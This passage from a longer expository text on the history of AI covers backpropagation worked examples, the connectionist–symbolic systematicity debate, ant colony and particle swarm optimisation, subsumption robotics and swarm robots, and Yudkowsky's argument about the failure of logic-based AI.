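The smallest case is a chain of three units. An input of 1 reaches a hidden unit through a weight of 0.5, and the hidden unit reaches the output unit through a weight of 2. The right answer for this example is 0. The hidden unit's total is 0.5, so the logistic function gives it an output of 0.622. The output unit's total is 2 × 0.622, or about 1.245, which the logistic function turns into an answer of 0.776, much too high.

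If the error is half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, the rate at which it changes with the first weight is the product of five numbers: the difference itself (0.776), the slope at the output unit (0.776 × 0.224 = 0.174), the weight between the two units (2), the slope at the hidden unit (0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235) and the input (1). The product is about 0.063. Because it is positive, increasing the weight would increase the error, so training should reduce the weight. If the size of each step is 1 times this rate, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.437. Running the same example again then gives 0.771 instead of 0.776.

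Each improvement is tiny, so training takes many repetitions. Papert discusses a network from 1986 that learned exclusive-or by this method after 2,232 presentations, about 558 for each of the four possible inputs. He thought one could be impressed that it learned the task at all, or by how slowly it learned something trivial for a programmer. He preferred to ask which tasks such a network would learn faster or slower, and why. Nobody had a theory that answered this.

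Backpropagation also lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee. It can stop at weights that no small change would improve, even if much better weights exist. Even so, the deep learning systems that have dominated AI since 2012 still use it to train vastly larger networks.

### Why connectionists expected less brittleness

A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. For example, a unit might recognise cats from 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and have a threshold of 5. A cat with every feature totals 10. A cat that has lost its tail and an ear might have only 95 of the features, but its total is still 9.5, so the unit turns on. A rule that required all 100 features would not match this cat, and the program would fail to recognise it unless someone had written another rule that did.

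Knowledge in a network is also spread over many weights, and each weight helps with many examples. If ten of the connections to the cat unit break, a complete cat still produces a total of 9. This is why networks degrade gracefully. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), set out this part of the connectionists' case before attacking it. Brain damage usually worsens performance by degrees rather than deleting particular facts. People who only partly understand a task still do something reasonable, whereas a rule-based program that finds no matching rule usually does nothing.

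The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that resistance to damage depends on how a machine is built, not on whether it uses symbols. This seems right, since an engineer can store each rule in several places so that losing one copy does no harm. They also argued that rules need not be all-or-nothing, because a symbolic program can match patterns and weigh principles by degrees.

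Generalising by similarity is a better reason to expect less brittleness, but it works only when similar cases need similar answers. Exclusive-or is hard for a perceptron because changing either input always reverses the right answer. Medicine has less extreme examples. A network trained on MYCIN's successful cases would have produced an answer for the unfamiliar cholera patient, but it might well have repeated MYCIN's mistake, since cholera is a bacterial infection like the others.

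### Learning the past tense of English verbs

*Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in two volumes in 1986 by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group, became the best-known text of the connectionist revival. One chapter challenged apparently strong evidence that the mind uses rules. Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". They can also produce past tenses for invented verbs, such as "ricked" for "rick". They therefore seem to have learned the rule "add -ed" and to apply it too widely for a while.

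In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to build a network that formed past tenses as if it followed a rule, without containing one. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on each other. A rule can describe the pattern, but the process that forms it doesn't contain that rule.

The network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, with no hidden layer, which gave 211,600 weights. Each unit stood for a combination of three features, one from each of three neighbouring sounds. One input unit, for example, turned on if the stem contained a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came". The weights started at zero and changed by the perceptron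 rule. Unlike in a standard perceptron, each output unit turned on with a probability that depended on its total weighted input.

Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. The network saw each one ten times and soon did well on them. Training then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 another 190 times. Its performance on the irregular verbs immediately got worse, and for about 20 rounds forms like "gived" were stronger in its output than the correct ones. It then slowly recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

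A toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs helps explain the dip. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible patterns, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it stays the same. When Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on just the exception and one regular pattern, it learned both fairly well. When they trained it on all 18, each round had 17 examples of the rule and one of the exception, and after ten rounds the network wrongly applied the rule to the exception. Once it had nearly mastered the regular patterns, they changed the weights little, so the exception could have more effect. After 500 rounds the network got nearly everything right.

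The more important test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training data. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was among the answers it produced with reasonable strength, and for 48 it was the only such answer. The network never gave a verb the wrong regular ending, such as the "t" sound of "liked" on a verb that takes the "d" sound of "loved". For some irregular verbs it produced the right form by analogy, including "wept" and "clung", though it also produced "weeped" and "clinged".

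The network had clearly learned something general, but it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland thought people were unlikely to make such errors, and suggested that extra connections among the output units could filter them out. They also pointed out that children are not perfect at applying rules. In one classic study, young children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. But the children did not say things like "membled", and a program that adds "-ed" by rule would have correctly produced "mailed".

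Defenders of rules objected that the dip came from the training schedule, since it began exactly when the experimenters added 410 verbs at once. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that the schedule exaggerated the change in what children hear and learn, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. A harder objection is that the network receives only the sound of a verb. "Break" and "brake" sound the same, so it cannot produce "broke" for one and "braked" for the other. People know which verb they mean, and a simple list of rules and exceptions could use that knowledge too. A larger network with inputs for meaning could avoid this problem, so the objection counts against this design more than against networks in general.

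The argument over this chapter lasted for decades. In a later defence of networks, McClelland and Patterson wrote that a theory of rules predicts that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it without regard to a verb's sound or meaning. A network theory, they said, predicts gradual learning that is sensitive to both, and they reported that researchers had observed this pattern. McClelland was not a neutral judge, and a defender of rules could drop the prediction of suddenness. Twenty-five years after the original chapter, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear who had won, but they said that its central ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

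### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the more general objection that networks of this kind could not explain how people think, however well they handled verbs. Their argument has four steps.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
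3. Connectionist networks have no such structured representations.
4. So either a network fails to explain thought, or it explains it only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the theory of the mind is still a theory of symbols.

For the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is like that. They thought that animals were systematic too, and were prepared to bet that no animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle without being able to learn the reverse.

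They preferred this argument from systematicity to the older one that people can understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could deny the older claim, since people struggle with even short sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity relies only on ordinary sentences about John and Mary.

The second and third premises concern what happens inside the system. If a mind stores "John loves Mary" as an arrangement of three symbols, the same symbols and rule of arrangement also give "Mary loves John". In a network, one unit might stand for John loving Mary and another for Mary loving John. Only the labels make these units look related, and someone could build a network that has just one of them. Similarly, a network could infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store", yet fail to infer it from "John and Mary and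 Susan went to the store".

A connectionist could answer that engineers can always build a network with units for both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply and argued that connectionists also had to explain why every mind that can think one of these thoughts can think the other. They said the only known mechanism that produced this systematicity everywhere was a symbol system.

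The argument is therefore strong against the simplest networks, but it cannot rule out all networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network would be systematic. They needed to show that a network can be systematic in no other way, but for this they relied mostly on the lack of an alternative in 1988.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is also about human psychology, which matters when applying it to AI. If a network learned by itself to implement a symbol system, they would say that we had learned nothing new about the mind. But an engineer would welcome this result, because nobody would have had to write the rules. For AI, the argument's only serious threat is its claim that networks fail to be systematic. A system that could handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" would be brittle in the way that connectionists hoped to avoid.

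### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist at the University of Colorado, disputed the third premise. He agreed that networks must represent structure, but denied that this requires a separate unit for each thought. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, he showed how patterns of activity over many units can have parts.

His method, the tensor product, uses one list of numbers for each thing and one for each role it can play. It puts John in the role of lover by multiplying every number in John's list by every number in the role's list. It represents the whole thought by doing this for each thing and its role, then adding the results.

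Suppose John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Four units are then enough to hold the thought that John loves Mary, arranged here in two rows:

| Part of the thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Mary as loved one | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |

The network can recover both John and Mary from the sum, even though no unit in it stands for either. It finds the lover by multiplying each row by the lover's list, adding up the products, and dividing by 2, the sum of the squares of the numbers in that list. The first row gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), which is John. The same calculation with the loved one's list gives (1, 3), which is Mary. Swapping the roles makes the rows 3, −1 and 4, 2, so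 "Mary loves John" is a different pattern made from the same parts.

With more units, the same method can represent longer sentences and parts that have parts of their own. If the lists for the roles are too similar, or there are more roles than the units can keep apart, the answers become blurred, but they do not all fail at once. Smolensky also showed that the verb network's combinations of neighbouring sounds were a version of this scheme with some units left out, so that network already had a kind of structure, though only for the sounds in a word.

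Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution and described his vectors as encodings of classical trees, the branching structures that symbol systems use. This returns to the second half of the dilemma, because if the trees explain why thought is systematic, the vectors may be only a way of storing them. Smolensky hoped that a network could also work on a whole structure at once, satisfying many soft constraints in parallel instead of moving symbols one step at a time.

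Smolensky refuted the claim that a network cannot represent structured thoughts. But he chose the representation himself, as Lenat's team did for Cyc, and a network trained on examples might not learn a similar one. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks become systematic.

### Tests of systematicity

The best-known experiment is by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had shown in 2018 that the networks of the time often failed badly at combining familiar words in new ways. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they tried to train a network directly to do this. They used small invented languages in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles.

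Twenty-five people studied 14 examples from one such language and then responded to ten new instructions, getting exactly the right answer about 81 percent of the time. Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of these languages. The meanings of the words changed each time, so memorising them was useless. Given the same 14 examples, the network got about 82 percent right and made some of the same kinds of errors as people. It used a standard design for language models, with no symbol system built in.

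This is good evidence against the claim that only a built-in symbol system could produce systematic behaviour. Training supplied the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn had found missing. But the result also supports part of their case, because the ability came from special training and did not follow from the network's design. In other tests, the network failed completely when the right answer was longer than those in its training, or when a sentence had a new kind of structure.

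Today's large language models are harder to test fairly. They handle "Mary loves John" easily, but they have probably seen nearly every short sentence of this kind in training. A 1994 paper by the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished grades of systematicity by how freely a system can recombine words. A strongly systematic system can understand a word in a position where it never appeared in training. For example, it can understand "Mary loves John" even if Mary was only ever the one loved in its training examples. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of this research, finds that many current tests do not meet this standard. It also argues that strong systematicity is difficult to test in large models because researchers cannot see what was in their training data. Researchers may therefore have to limit claims about it to networks they have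 trained themselves.

Researchers who control the training data can measure how systematic a model is. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) proposes to measure how far a model's accuracy drops between a base set of sentences and new sentences made by recombining their parts. For example, a model that got 95 percent of the base set and 60 percent of the recombinations right would have a drop of 35 points. A perfectly systematic model would have no drop, but neither would a model that was equally bad at both, so the measure is useful only alongside the accuracy itself.

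The choice of task also matters. *CompoST* (2025), a test in which language models translate questions into a formal database language, is motivated by the concern that many tasks require less recombination than they appear to, so a model can do well by taking shortcuts. The 2025 survey reports that datasets meant to measure the same ability have ranked the same methods differently, so a high score on one dataset is weak evidence of a general ability.

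Perfect scores would show that networks can behave systematically, which is what matters most for brittleness. But they would leave part of the 1988 argument unsettled, because a network could behave systematically either by implementing symbols or in some other way, and its answers would be the same. Finding out which would require examining how the network represents John, Mary and who loves whom.

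## How swarm-style systems get behaviour from many simple units

An ant colony has nothing like backpropagation to correct its units. Each ant reacts to what it meets, and the colony's behaviour comes from the way these reactions affect one another. People who hope to build AI along these lines have made three claims, which they often run together:

- Swarms of simple units are good at optimisation, such as finding short routes.
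- Robots can act sensibly without a central model of the world.
- A mind is itself a colony of simple parts.

Only the claim about minds is directly about general intelligence, but nearly all the evidence concerns routes and robots.

### Two branches to the same food

The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" while studying termites, to describe coordination through marks in the environment. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle explain in *Ant Colony Optimization* (2006) that these marks work only locally, because an insect has to visit a mark to pick up its information.

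The standard example is an ant colony that settled on the shorter of two paths, but Deneubourg's group also tested paths of equal length. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two identical branches. The whole colony still ended up on one branch, and over many trials the colony chose each branch about half the time. The ants did this without measuring anything. A few more ants happened to cross one branch early on, and their scent drew others, who added more scent.

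Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, described the version with unequal branches, which later accounts often date to 1990. The short branch had a head start because ants that took it both ways got home first. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports 14 trials in which one branch was twice as long as the other, and in most of them the colony chose the short one. In another 18 trials, the researchers opened the short branch half an hour late, and the colony went on using the long one because this species' scent fades too slowly for the colony to switch.

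The group also had a formula for the choice. If m₁ ants have used the first branch and m₂ have used the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is

(m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ]

The model fits the experiments best when k is about 20 and h is about 2. After ten ants have used the first branch and none the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is 30²/(30² + 20²), or 69 percent. After a hundred, it is 97 percent. The first few ants make little difference, but a modest lead soon grows until nearly every ant takes the same branch.

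How simple the ants are depends on the species. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* describes robots that were programmed to wander and avoid obstacles and had no representation of forks in the path. At forks they behaved much like Argentine ants. But in the black garden ant, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that U-turns contributed much more to the choice of the short path than scent laid in both directions did. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* adds that an ant of this species relies more on its own memory of the route than on scent. Memory moved ants' choices 25 to 45 percent above chance, and scent moved them 11 to 34 percent. Because these ants remember the route, Kelly's "dumb parts" does not describe them well.

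### The ant colony algorithm

Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni turned this behaviour into a program called Ant System in 1991. For the travelling-salesman problem, the program stores a number for every pair of cities, which plays the part of the scent on the link between them. Each artificial ant starts in a random city and visits all the others once. At every step it picks the next city by chance, and the odds of picking a particular unvisited city are in proportion to

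(scent on the link)^α × (1/length of the link)^β

The settings α and β determine how much scent and distance count. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every link:

new scent = (1 − ρ) × old scent + the deposits of the ants that used the link

Here ρ is the rate of evaporation. Each ant's deposit is a constant divided by the length of its whole tour, so shorter tours leave more scent.

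The smallest case has two paths to the same food, of lengths 1 and 2. Suppose each starts with a scent of 1, half of the scent evaporates in each round, and an ant deposits 1 divided by the length of its path. Ten ants set out and split evenly, since only scent guides them in this example. The short path ends the round with 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 5.5 and the long one with 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.0. In the next round the short path therefore draws 5.5/8.5 of the ants, or about 65 percent. If the ants always divide exactly in proportion to the scent, this continues as follows:

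| After round | Scent on short path | Scent on long path | Share of ants then taking the short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 65% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 74% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 80% |

Evaporation lets the artificial colony recover from the mistake that trapped the real one. If the long path has been the only one for many rounds, its scent levels off at 10. If the short path then opens with a scent of 1, it attracts one ant in eleven at first but more than half after seven rounds. Without evaporation, a hundred rounds on the long path would have built up a scent of about 500, and an ant would try the short path only about once in 500 trips. This is why programmers make artificial scent evaporate faster than any real pheromone.

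The distance term has no counterpart in Deneubourg's experiments. Bonabeau and colleagues give α = 1 and β = 5 as typical values. With these values and equal scent, an artificial ant is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to go to a city one kilometre away as to one two kilometres away. Before the colony has learned anything, its ants therefore mostly head for the nearest city, using a table of distances that real ants don't have.

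Later ant algorithms moved further from biology. Dorigo and Stützle (2019) report in *Ant Colony Optimization* that Ant System, tested on up to 75 cities, matched other general-purpose methods but could not compete with the best programs written specially for the problem. Researchers have since abandoned it. In its most successful successors, only the ant with the best tour leaves scent at the end of a round. Most also add a local search, which takes a finished tour and tries small changes, such as removing two links and reconnecting the pieces the other way round. Choosing the best tour means comparing all of them, which no single ant could do, and Dorigo and Stützle class such steps as centralised. The best ant algorithms still use scent but are no longer fully decentralised, so it is hard to credit their success to decentralisation.

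### Particle swarms

Kennedy and Eberhart's particle swarm optimisation suits problems whose answer is a set of numbers, such as the best settings for a machine. Each particle is one possible answer, and it moves around the space of answers with some velocity. It remembers the best position it has found, and it also has access to the best position that any particle in its group has found. In the common form of the rule,

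new velocity = w × old velocity + a × (own best − position) + b × (group's best − position)

and the particle then moves by its new velocity. The number w is fixed, while a and b vary randomly at every step. Suppose a particle is at 8 with a velocity of 1, its own best position is 6, and the group's best is 2. If w is 0.7 and the random draws make a 0.6 and b 0.9, the new velocity is 0.7 − 1.2 − 5.4 = −5.9, and the particle jumps to 2.1. It may overshoot good answers, but the overshooting also makes it search around them.

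### Ant algorithms at work

By 2006, according to Dorigo and colleagues, the Swiss company AntOptima had products that used ant algorithms to plan heating-oil deliveries for Pina Petroli and route hundreds of vehicles for firms such as the supermarket chain Migros. Other companies applied ant algorithms to factory scheduling. Dorigo and Stützle describe an ant algorithm for scheduling jobs on a single machine that, combined with a powerful local search, found the best known schedule for every problem in a standard test set on every run.

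Routing in communication networks looked even more promising because traffic changes constantly. AntNet sends out small packets that act as ants. They wait in the same queues as the data, so their travel time shows how congested a route is, and on the way back they strengthen or weaken the entries that direct data to its next stop. In one simulated test under heavy load, AntNet carried as much traffic as its best rival with much shorter delays. Bonabeau and colleagues added that intensive real-world testing would be useful. Ten years later, the Economist passage quoted in Slashdot's *Incorporating Swarm Intelligence Into Computer AI* (2010) still cited only simulations and small networks.

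Ant algorithms reinforce links that many good tours share, so they do poorly when the cities are scattered uniformly at random and many links look equally good. Bonabeau and colleagues say that many real problems have enough structure for this not to matter. For ant algorithms in general, theorists have proved only that they find the best answer given infinite time. Dorigo told Freiberger (2019), in *The power of ants*, that this "looks like a particularly useless result", though it does rule out algorithms that would never find it.

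### Ants against specialised solvers

The travelling-salesman problem allows the fairest comparison because researchers have tested many kinds of program on it for decades. The first difficulty for ant colony optimisation (ACO) is scale. *Applying ACO To Large Scale TSP Instances* (2017) points out that the memory needed to store pheromone levels grows with the square of the number of cities. For 200,000 cities, a full table has 40 billion entries.

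Researchers have since scaled ant colony optimization to large travelling salesman problems. Peake, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Techniques for Parallel Ant Colony Optimization on Large Problem Instances*, got within 1 to 2 percent of the best known tours on problems with at least 100,000 cities. *Improving Ant Colony Optimization Efficiency for Solving Large TSP Instances* (2022) got within 1 percent for 100,000 to 200,000 cities in under an hour on an ordinary eight-core processor, partly by limiting how far each new tour could depart from an earlier good one.

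Specialised solvers do far better. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) compares five of them on maps of 10,150 to 13,584 cities. On every map, each solver's tours averaged at most 0.03 percent longer than the shortest possible. These maps are smaller than the ones used to test the ants, but size doesn't explain the difference. On a map of the world with about 1.9 million places, a tour by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*.

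Such programs can also prove that no shorter tour exists. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a round trip of 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds that no reordering of the stops can shorten. Helsgaun's program LKH found the tour in December 2024 using a form of local search, and a second program, Concorde, proved it optimal about two months later. Concorde starts with an easier problem in which the salesman can split up, with half of him taking one road and half another. The answer is impossible in practice, so the program adds restrictions one by one that rule out impossible answers but keep every real tour.

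Ant algorithms are still useful. A delivery company may prefer a route within 1 percent of the best today to a perfect one in two months, and the ant framework adapts easily to problems that have no specialised solver. Some competing methods also use populations, so the results are not simply a win for central planning. Peake and colleagues compared their ants with genetic algorithms, which breed a population of tours by combining parts of good ones, and two of the five solvers in the 2025 comparison are also genetic algorithms. But specialised solvers remain the standard for comparison. *Beyond Static Priors* (2026), which uses a neural network to guide artificial ants, takes the results of a version of LKH as the zero point for measuring other methods.

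### Old methods under animal names

The success of ant colony and particle swarm optimisation led researchers to publish optimisers based on wolves, bats, fireflies and many other animals, though it is often unclear whether the animal analogy adds anything. The operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen argued in *Metaheuristics: the metaphor exposed* (2015) that many of these "novel" methods were known ideas with new vocabulary, and that their spread was driving the field away from science.

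Christian Camacho-Villalón, working with Dorigo and Stützle, tested this charge by setting aside the metaphors and comparing the equations. In 2019 they found that an optimiser based on water drops flowing in a river consisted of simplified or special cases of ant colony optimisation. The next year they examined the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms and found only ideas that particle swarm research had already introduced. Dorigo and Stützle have an interest in protecting the older methods, but anyone can check their comparison against the equations.

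In 2010, Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search, an optimiser modelled on musicians improvising, was a special case of a much older method. Zong Woo Geem, who invented harmony search, replied that an algorithm should be judged by its fitness and not its novelty. This is a reasonable defence of using such a method, but not of presenting it as new. If two methods are the same, their successes also should not be counted as separate evidence for swarms. Part of the field agrees with critics like Weyland. The Journal of Heuristics tells authors that it avoids articles that repackage old ideas as metaphors, and in 2022 a large group of researchers, including Dorigo, publicly called on other journals to do the same.

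### Robots without a world model

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then followed the route. Brooks thought this was slow and fragile. He argued for doing without the model, a bolder claim than the designers of ant algorithms needed to make. His subsumption architecture used layers of reflexes instead, all running at once. In his 1986 design, the bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a higher one sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer breaks, the lower one carries on.

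Yudkowsky's *Selling Nonapples* (2008), a critical account, gives the best-known example, an insect-like robot. When one of its legs hits an obstacle, the robot lifts the leg higher, without representing the obstacle or planning a way around it. If the leg still hits something, the reflex repeats, and an observer sees the robot climbing over rubble.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that intelligence needs no central model. He thought a robot does better to use the world itself as its model, since the world is always up to date. He also noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense well, but comparatively little time to get from them to people who play chess and write proofs. He inferred that moving and sensing were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once they were in place. This supports starting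 with insect-like robots, but it does not show that a robot could reach chess by adding more reflexes, and people do seem to plan using models of places they cannot see.

A robot that only reacts to what it currently senses cannot distinguish two places that look alike. Suppose a mail robot that tracks probabilities sees a door that is equally likely to be in corridor A or corridor B. It drives on, and its camera detects a window. Only corridor A has a window there. The camera would detect that window 80 percent of the time, and would falsely detect one in corridor B 10 percent of the time. The probability that the robot is in A is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. The robot can use this estimate to decide what to do at another door that looks the same in both corridors, whereas a robot that only reacts has to respond the same way in either corridor.

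According to Yudkowsky's paraphrase, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun made this criticism and added that a shared representation of probability makes it much easier to combine several unreliable sensors. A defender could reply that some of Brooks's layers were more than reflexes, because their modules could store information. Around 1990 his student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that learned a map of its surroundings. Each landmark on the map was a separate module connected to its neighbours, so Toto had a world model, though not a central one.

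### Vacuum cleaners, a desert race and robot football

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from Brooks's company iRobot, is this school's commercial success. Yudkowsky, who believed that it used subsumption, conceded that it had doubtless earned more money than Thrun's famous race. Reflexes work well for cleaning floors, because a robot that bounces around for long enough will clean most of a room without a map. But in 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map, which let the Roomba clean in straight rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

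In 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across 212 kilometres of desert. Teams learned the route only two hours before the start. Noisy sensors, rough ground and no time for long deliberation should have suited Brooks's approach. But Thrun's team from Stanford won with a car called Stanley, which combined its sensors' readings in a central probabilistic model of the terrain.

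This is good evidence that a central model can work in real time in a messy world, which Brooks had doubted. It is weaker evidence against decentralised control. The team reported that Stanley's software had no master process and that each module ran at its own pace without waiting for the others, as Brooks had recommended. Stanley differed from Brooks's robots mainly in that its modules shared a model.

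Thrun had earlier written a programming language in which probabilities are a basic data type and a programmer can leave gaps for the machine to fill in from examples. He used it to program a mail-delivery robot that could navigate corridors, which took 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training. He said comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code. In another case, 52 lines replaced a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position. Yudkowsky contrasts this with subsumption, which he calls nearly impossible to program because a programmer who gives up central control has to restore order by hand. The figures are Thrun's own, and they leave out the code inside the language. One reader noted that the Stanford team's paper on the race did not mention the language, so the 137-line robot and the victory are separate pieces of evidence.

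Another reader, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reported nearly the opposite about subsumption. A roboticist whose German team had won the robot-football world cup a few years earlier had told him that people liked subsumption because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that, as far as he knew, all the top teams used it. This account is second-hand, but it comes from a winner of an open competition, while Yudkowsky called his own investigations "meager". Yudkowsky replied that he would treat his view as unstable until he had more evidence. Both reports could be true, because football robots must react quickly on a small pitch where they can usually see the ball, while a car in a desert has to combine many uncertain readings of the ground ahead.

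### Swarms of robots

Swarm robotics combines ideas from ant behaviour and subsumption by having many robots follow simple local rules. *Swarm Smarts* (Bonabeau and Théraulaz, 2000) describes an experiment by Ronald Kube and Hong Zhang at the University of Alberta. Their robots had to push a heavy box towards a light without communicating. Each one looked for the box, touched it, moved until the box was between itself and the light, and pushed. The robots got in each other's way and sometimes moved the box backwards, but they eventually got it there. Bonabeau and Théraulaz acknowledge that far more efficient methods exist and recommend this one for robots that must be tiny or cheap.

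Later swarms were larger. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard had 1,024 coin-sized robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. The robots used only local signals, but each carried a picture of the complete shape, so they were working from a plan. Drones in a light show are even less like a swarm in this sense, because they fly paths that a computer calculated in advance.

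Recent research has put some central control back into robot swarms. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (2024), Weixu Zhu, Dorigo and colleagues let flying and driving robots form temporary hierarchies, in which one robot acts as the "brain" and another takes over if it fails. In 2025 Matthew Devlin and colleagues described in *Science* a group of 20 disc-shaped robots that could flow like a liquid or lock together like a solid, in imitation of cells in an embryo. Each robot pushed against its neighbours, but a light shining on the whole group set their direction. Engineers find these mixtures of central and local control useful, though the tasks are still limited to movement, exploration and forming shapes.

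### A mind as a colony

In the updated text of Scientific American's *Swarm Smarts*, Bonabeau and Théraulaz conceded that swarm systems had been "inherently reactive" and lacked the overview for problems that need in-depth reasoning. They did not say that their programs could think, so anyone who expects general intelligence from swarms needs a further argument. The best-known ones are about the mind.

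Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a dialogue about an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. Her ants are no smarter than other ants, but she is a witty conversationalist. Her friend the anteater talks with her by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants' trails change. Hofstadter's point is that neurons don't understand English either. If thought can arise from brain cells, the fact that ants cannot think doesn't show that a colony can't. The dialogue answers this objection well, but it gives no reason to expect that any real colony thinks, or that a programmer could find rules to make one think.

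In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky tried to say what the parts of a human mind might be, and he called them agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others to begin the tower, add blocks to it and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of these agents understands towers. If Builder is working to continue the tower while another agent, Wrecker, is working to knock it down, the conflict weakens the agent in charge of playing with blocks, and hunger or sleep may take over.

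*The Society of Mind* offers a thesis about general intelligence, but it gives little support to swarms in particular. Minsky's agents have managers, unlike ants. They can also be of any kind, including symbol-manipulating ones, so Cyc's specialised reasoners would qualify as a society. The book presents its theory in 270 short essays, without a working program or an experiment that could show it to be wrong. Its most testable suggestion is that a collection of narrow abilities, properly organised, could amount to a general one. Minsky had no parts capable enough to try this on a large scale, but people who build groups of language models now have them.

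## Whether the failure of logic-based AI supports its rivals

Supporters of neural networks and swarms often took the long failure of logic-based AI as a reason to expect an opposite approach to succeed. Yudkowsky attacked this inference in two essays in November 2008, though he thought the usual kind of logic-based program would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon. He based this on his own view of what intelligence is, not on the failure of such programs so far.

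### Two camps

One of his arguments concerns the habit of dividing AI into two sides. It has four steps:

1. The failure of a technique shows at most that this technique, as people have used it, is not enough.
2. There are a great many possible techniques, and most of them would not work either.
3. So the failure of one technique is little reason to expect success from any particular other one.
4. It looks like a good reason only when people sort all techniques into two camps, because then every failure in one camp seems to support the other.

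An AI technique's years of failure are not a reason for everyone to adopt one particular rival, because there are many other techniques. The same argument sounds much more convincing when the failed technique is called "logic" and the rival is called "the opposite of logic".

A system's failure also doesn't show which of its features was responsible. An unplugged computer stops working, but that is no reason to change its processor or remove its fan. The failed logic programs had many things in common besides logic. They all ran on silicon, for example, but their failure is not a reason to build AI from carbon instead. They also ran on machines with very little computing power by later standards, which turned out to matter a good deal.

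Yudkowsky pointed out that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. He didn't think this proved anything about them, but he argued that anyone who counted logic's failures against logic had to count these against networks. A commenter on the essay, signing as Marvin Minsky, suggested that many network failures went unreported. The commenter said that a physicist who shows that a popular theory cannot explain something may win a Nobel Prize, while a connectionist whose network cannot learn a pattern just keeps quiet about it.

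### Nonapples

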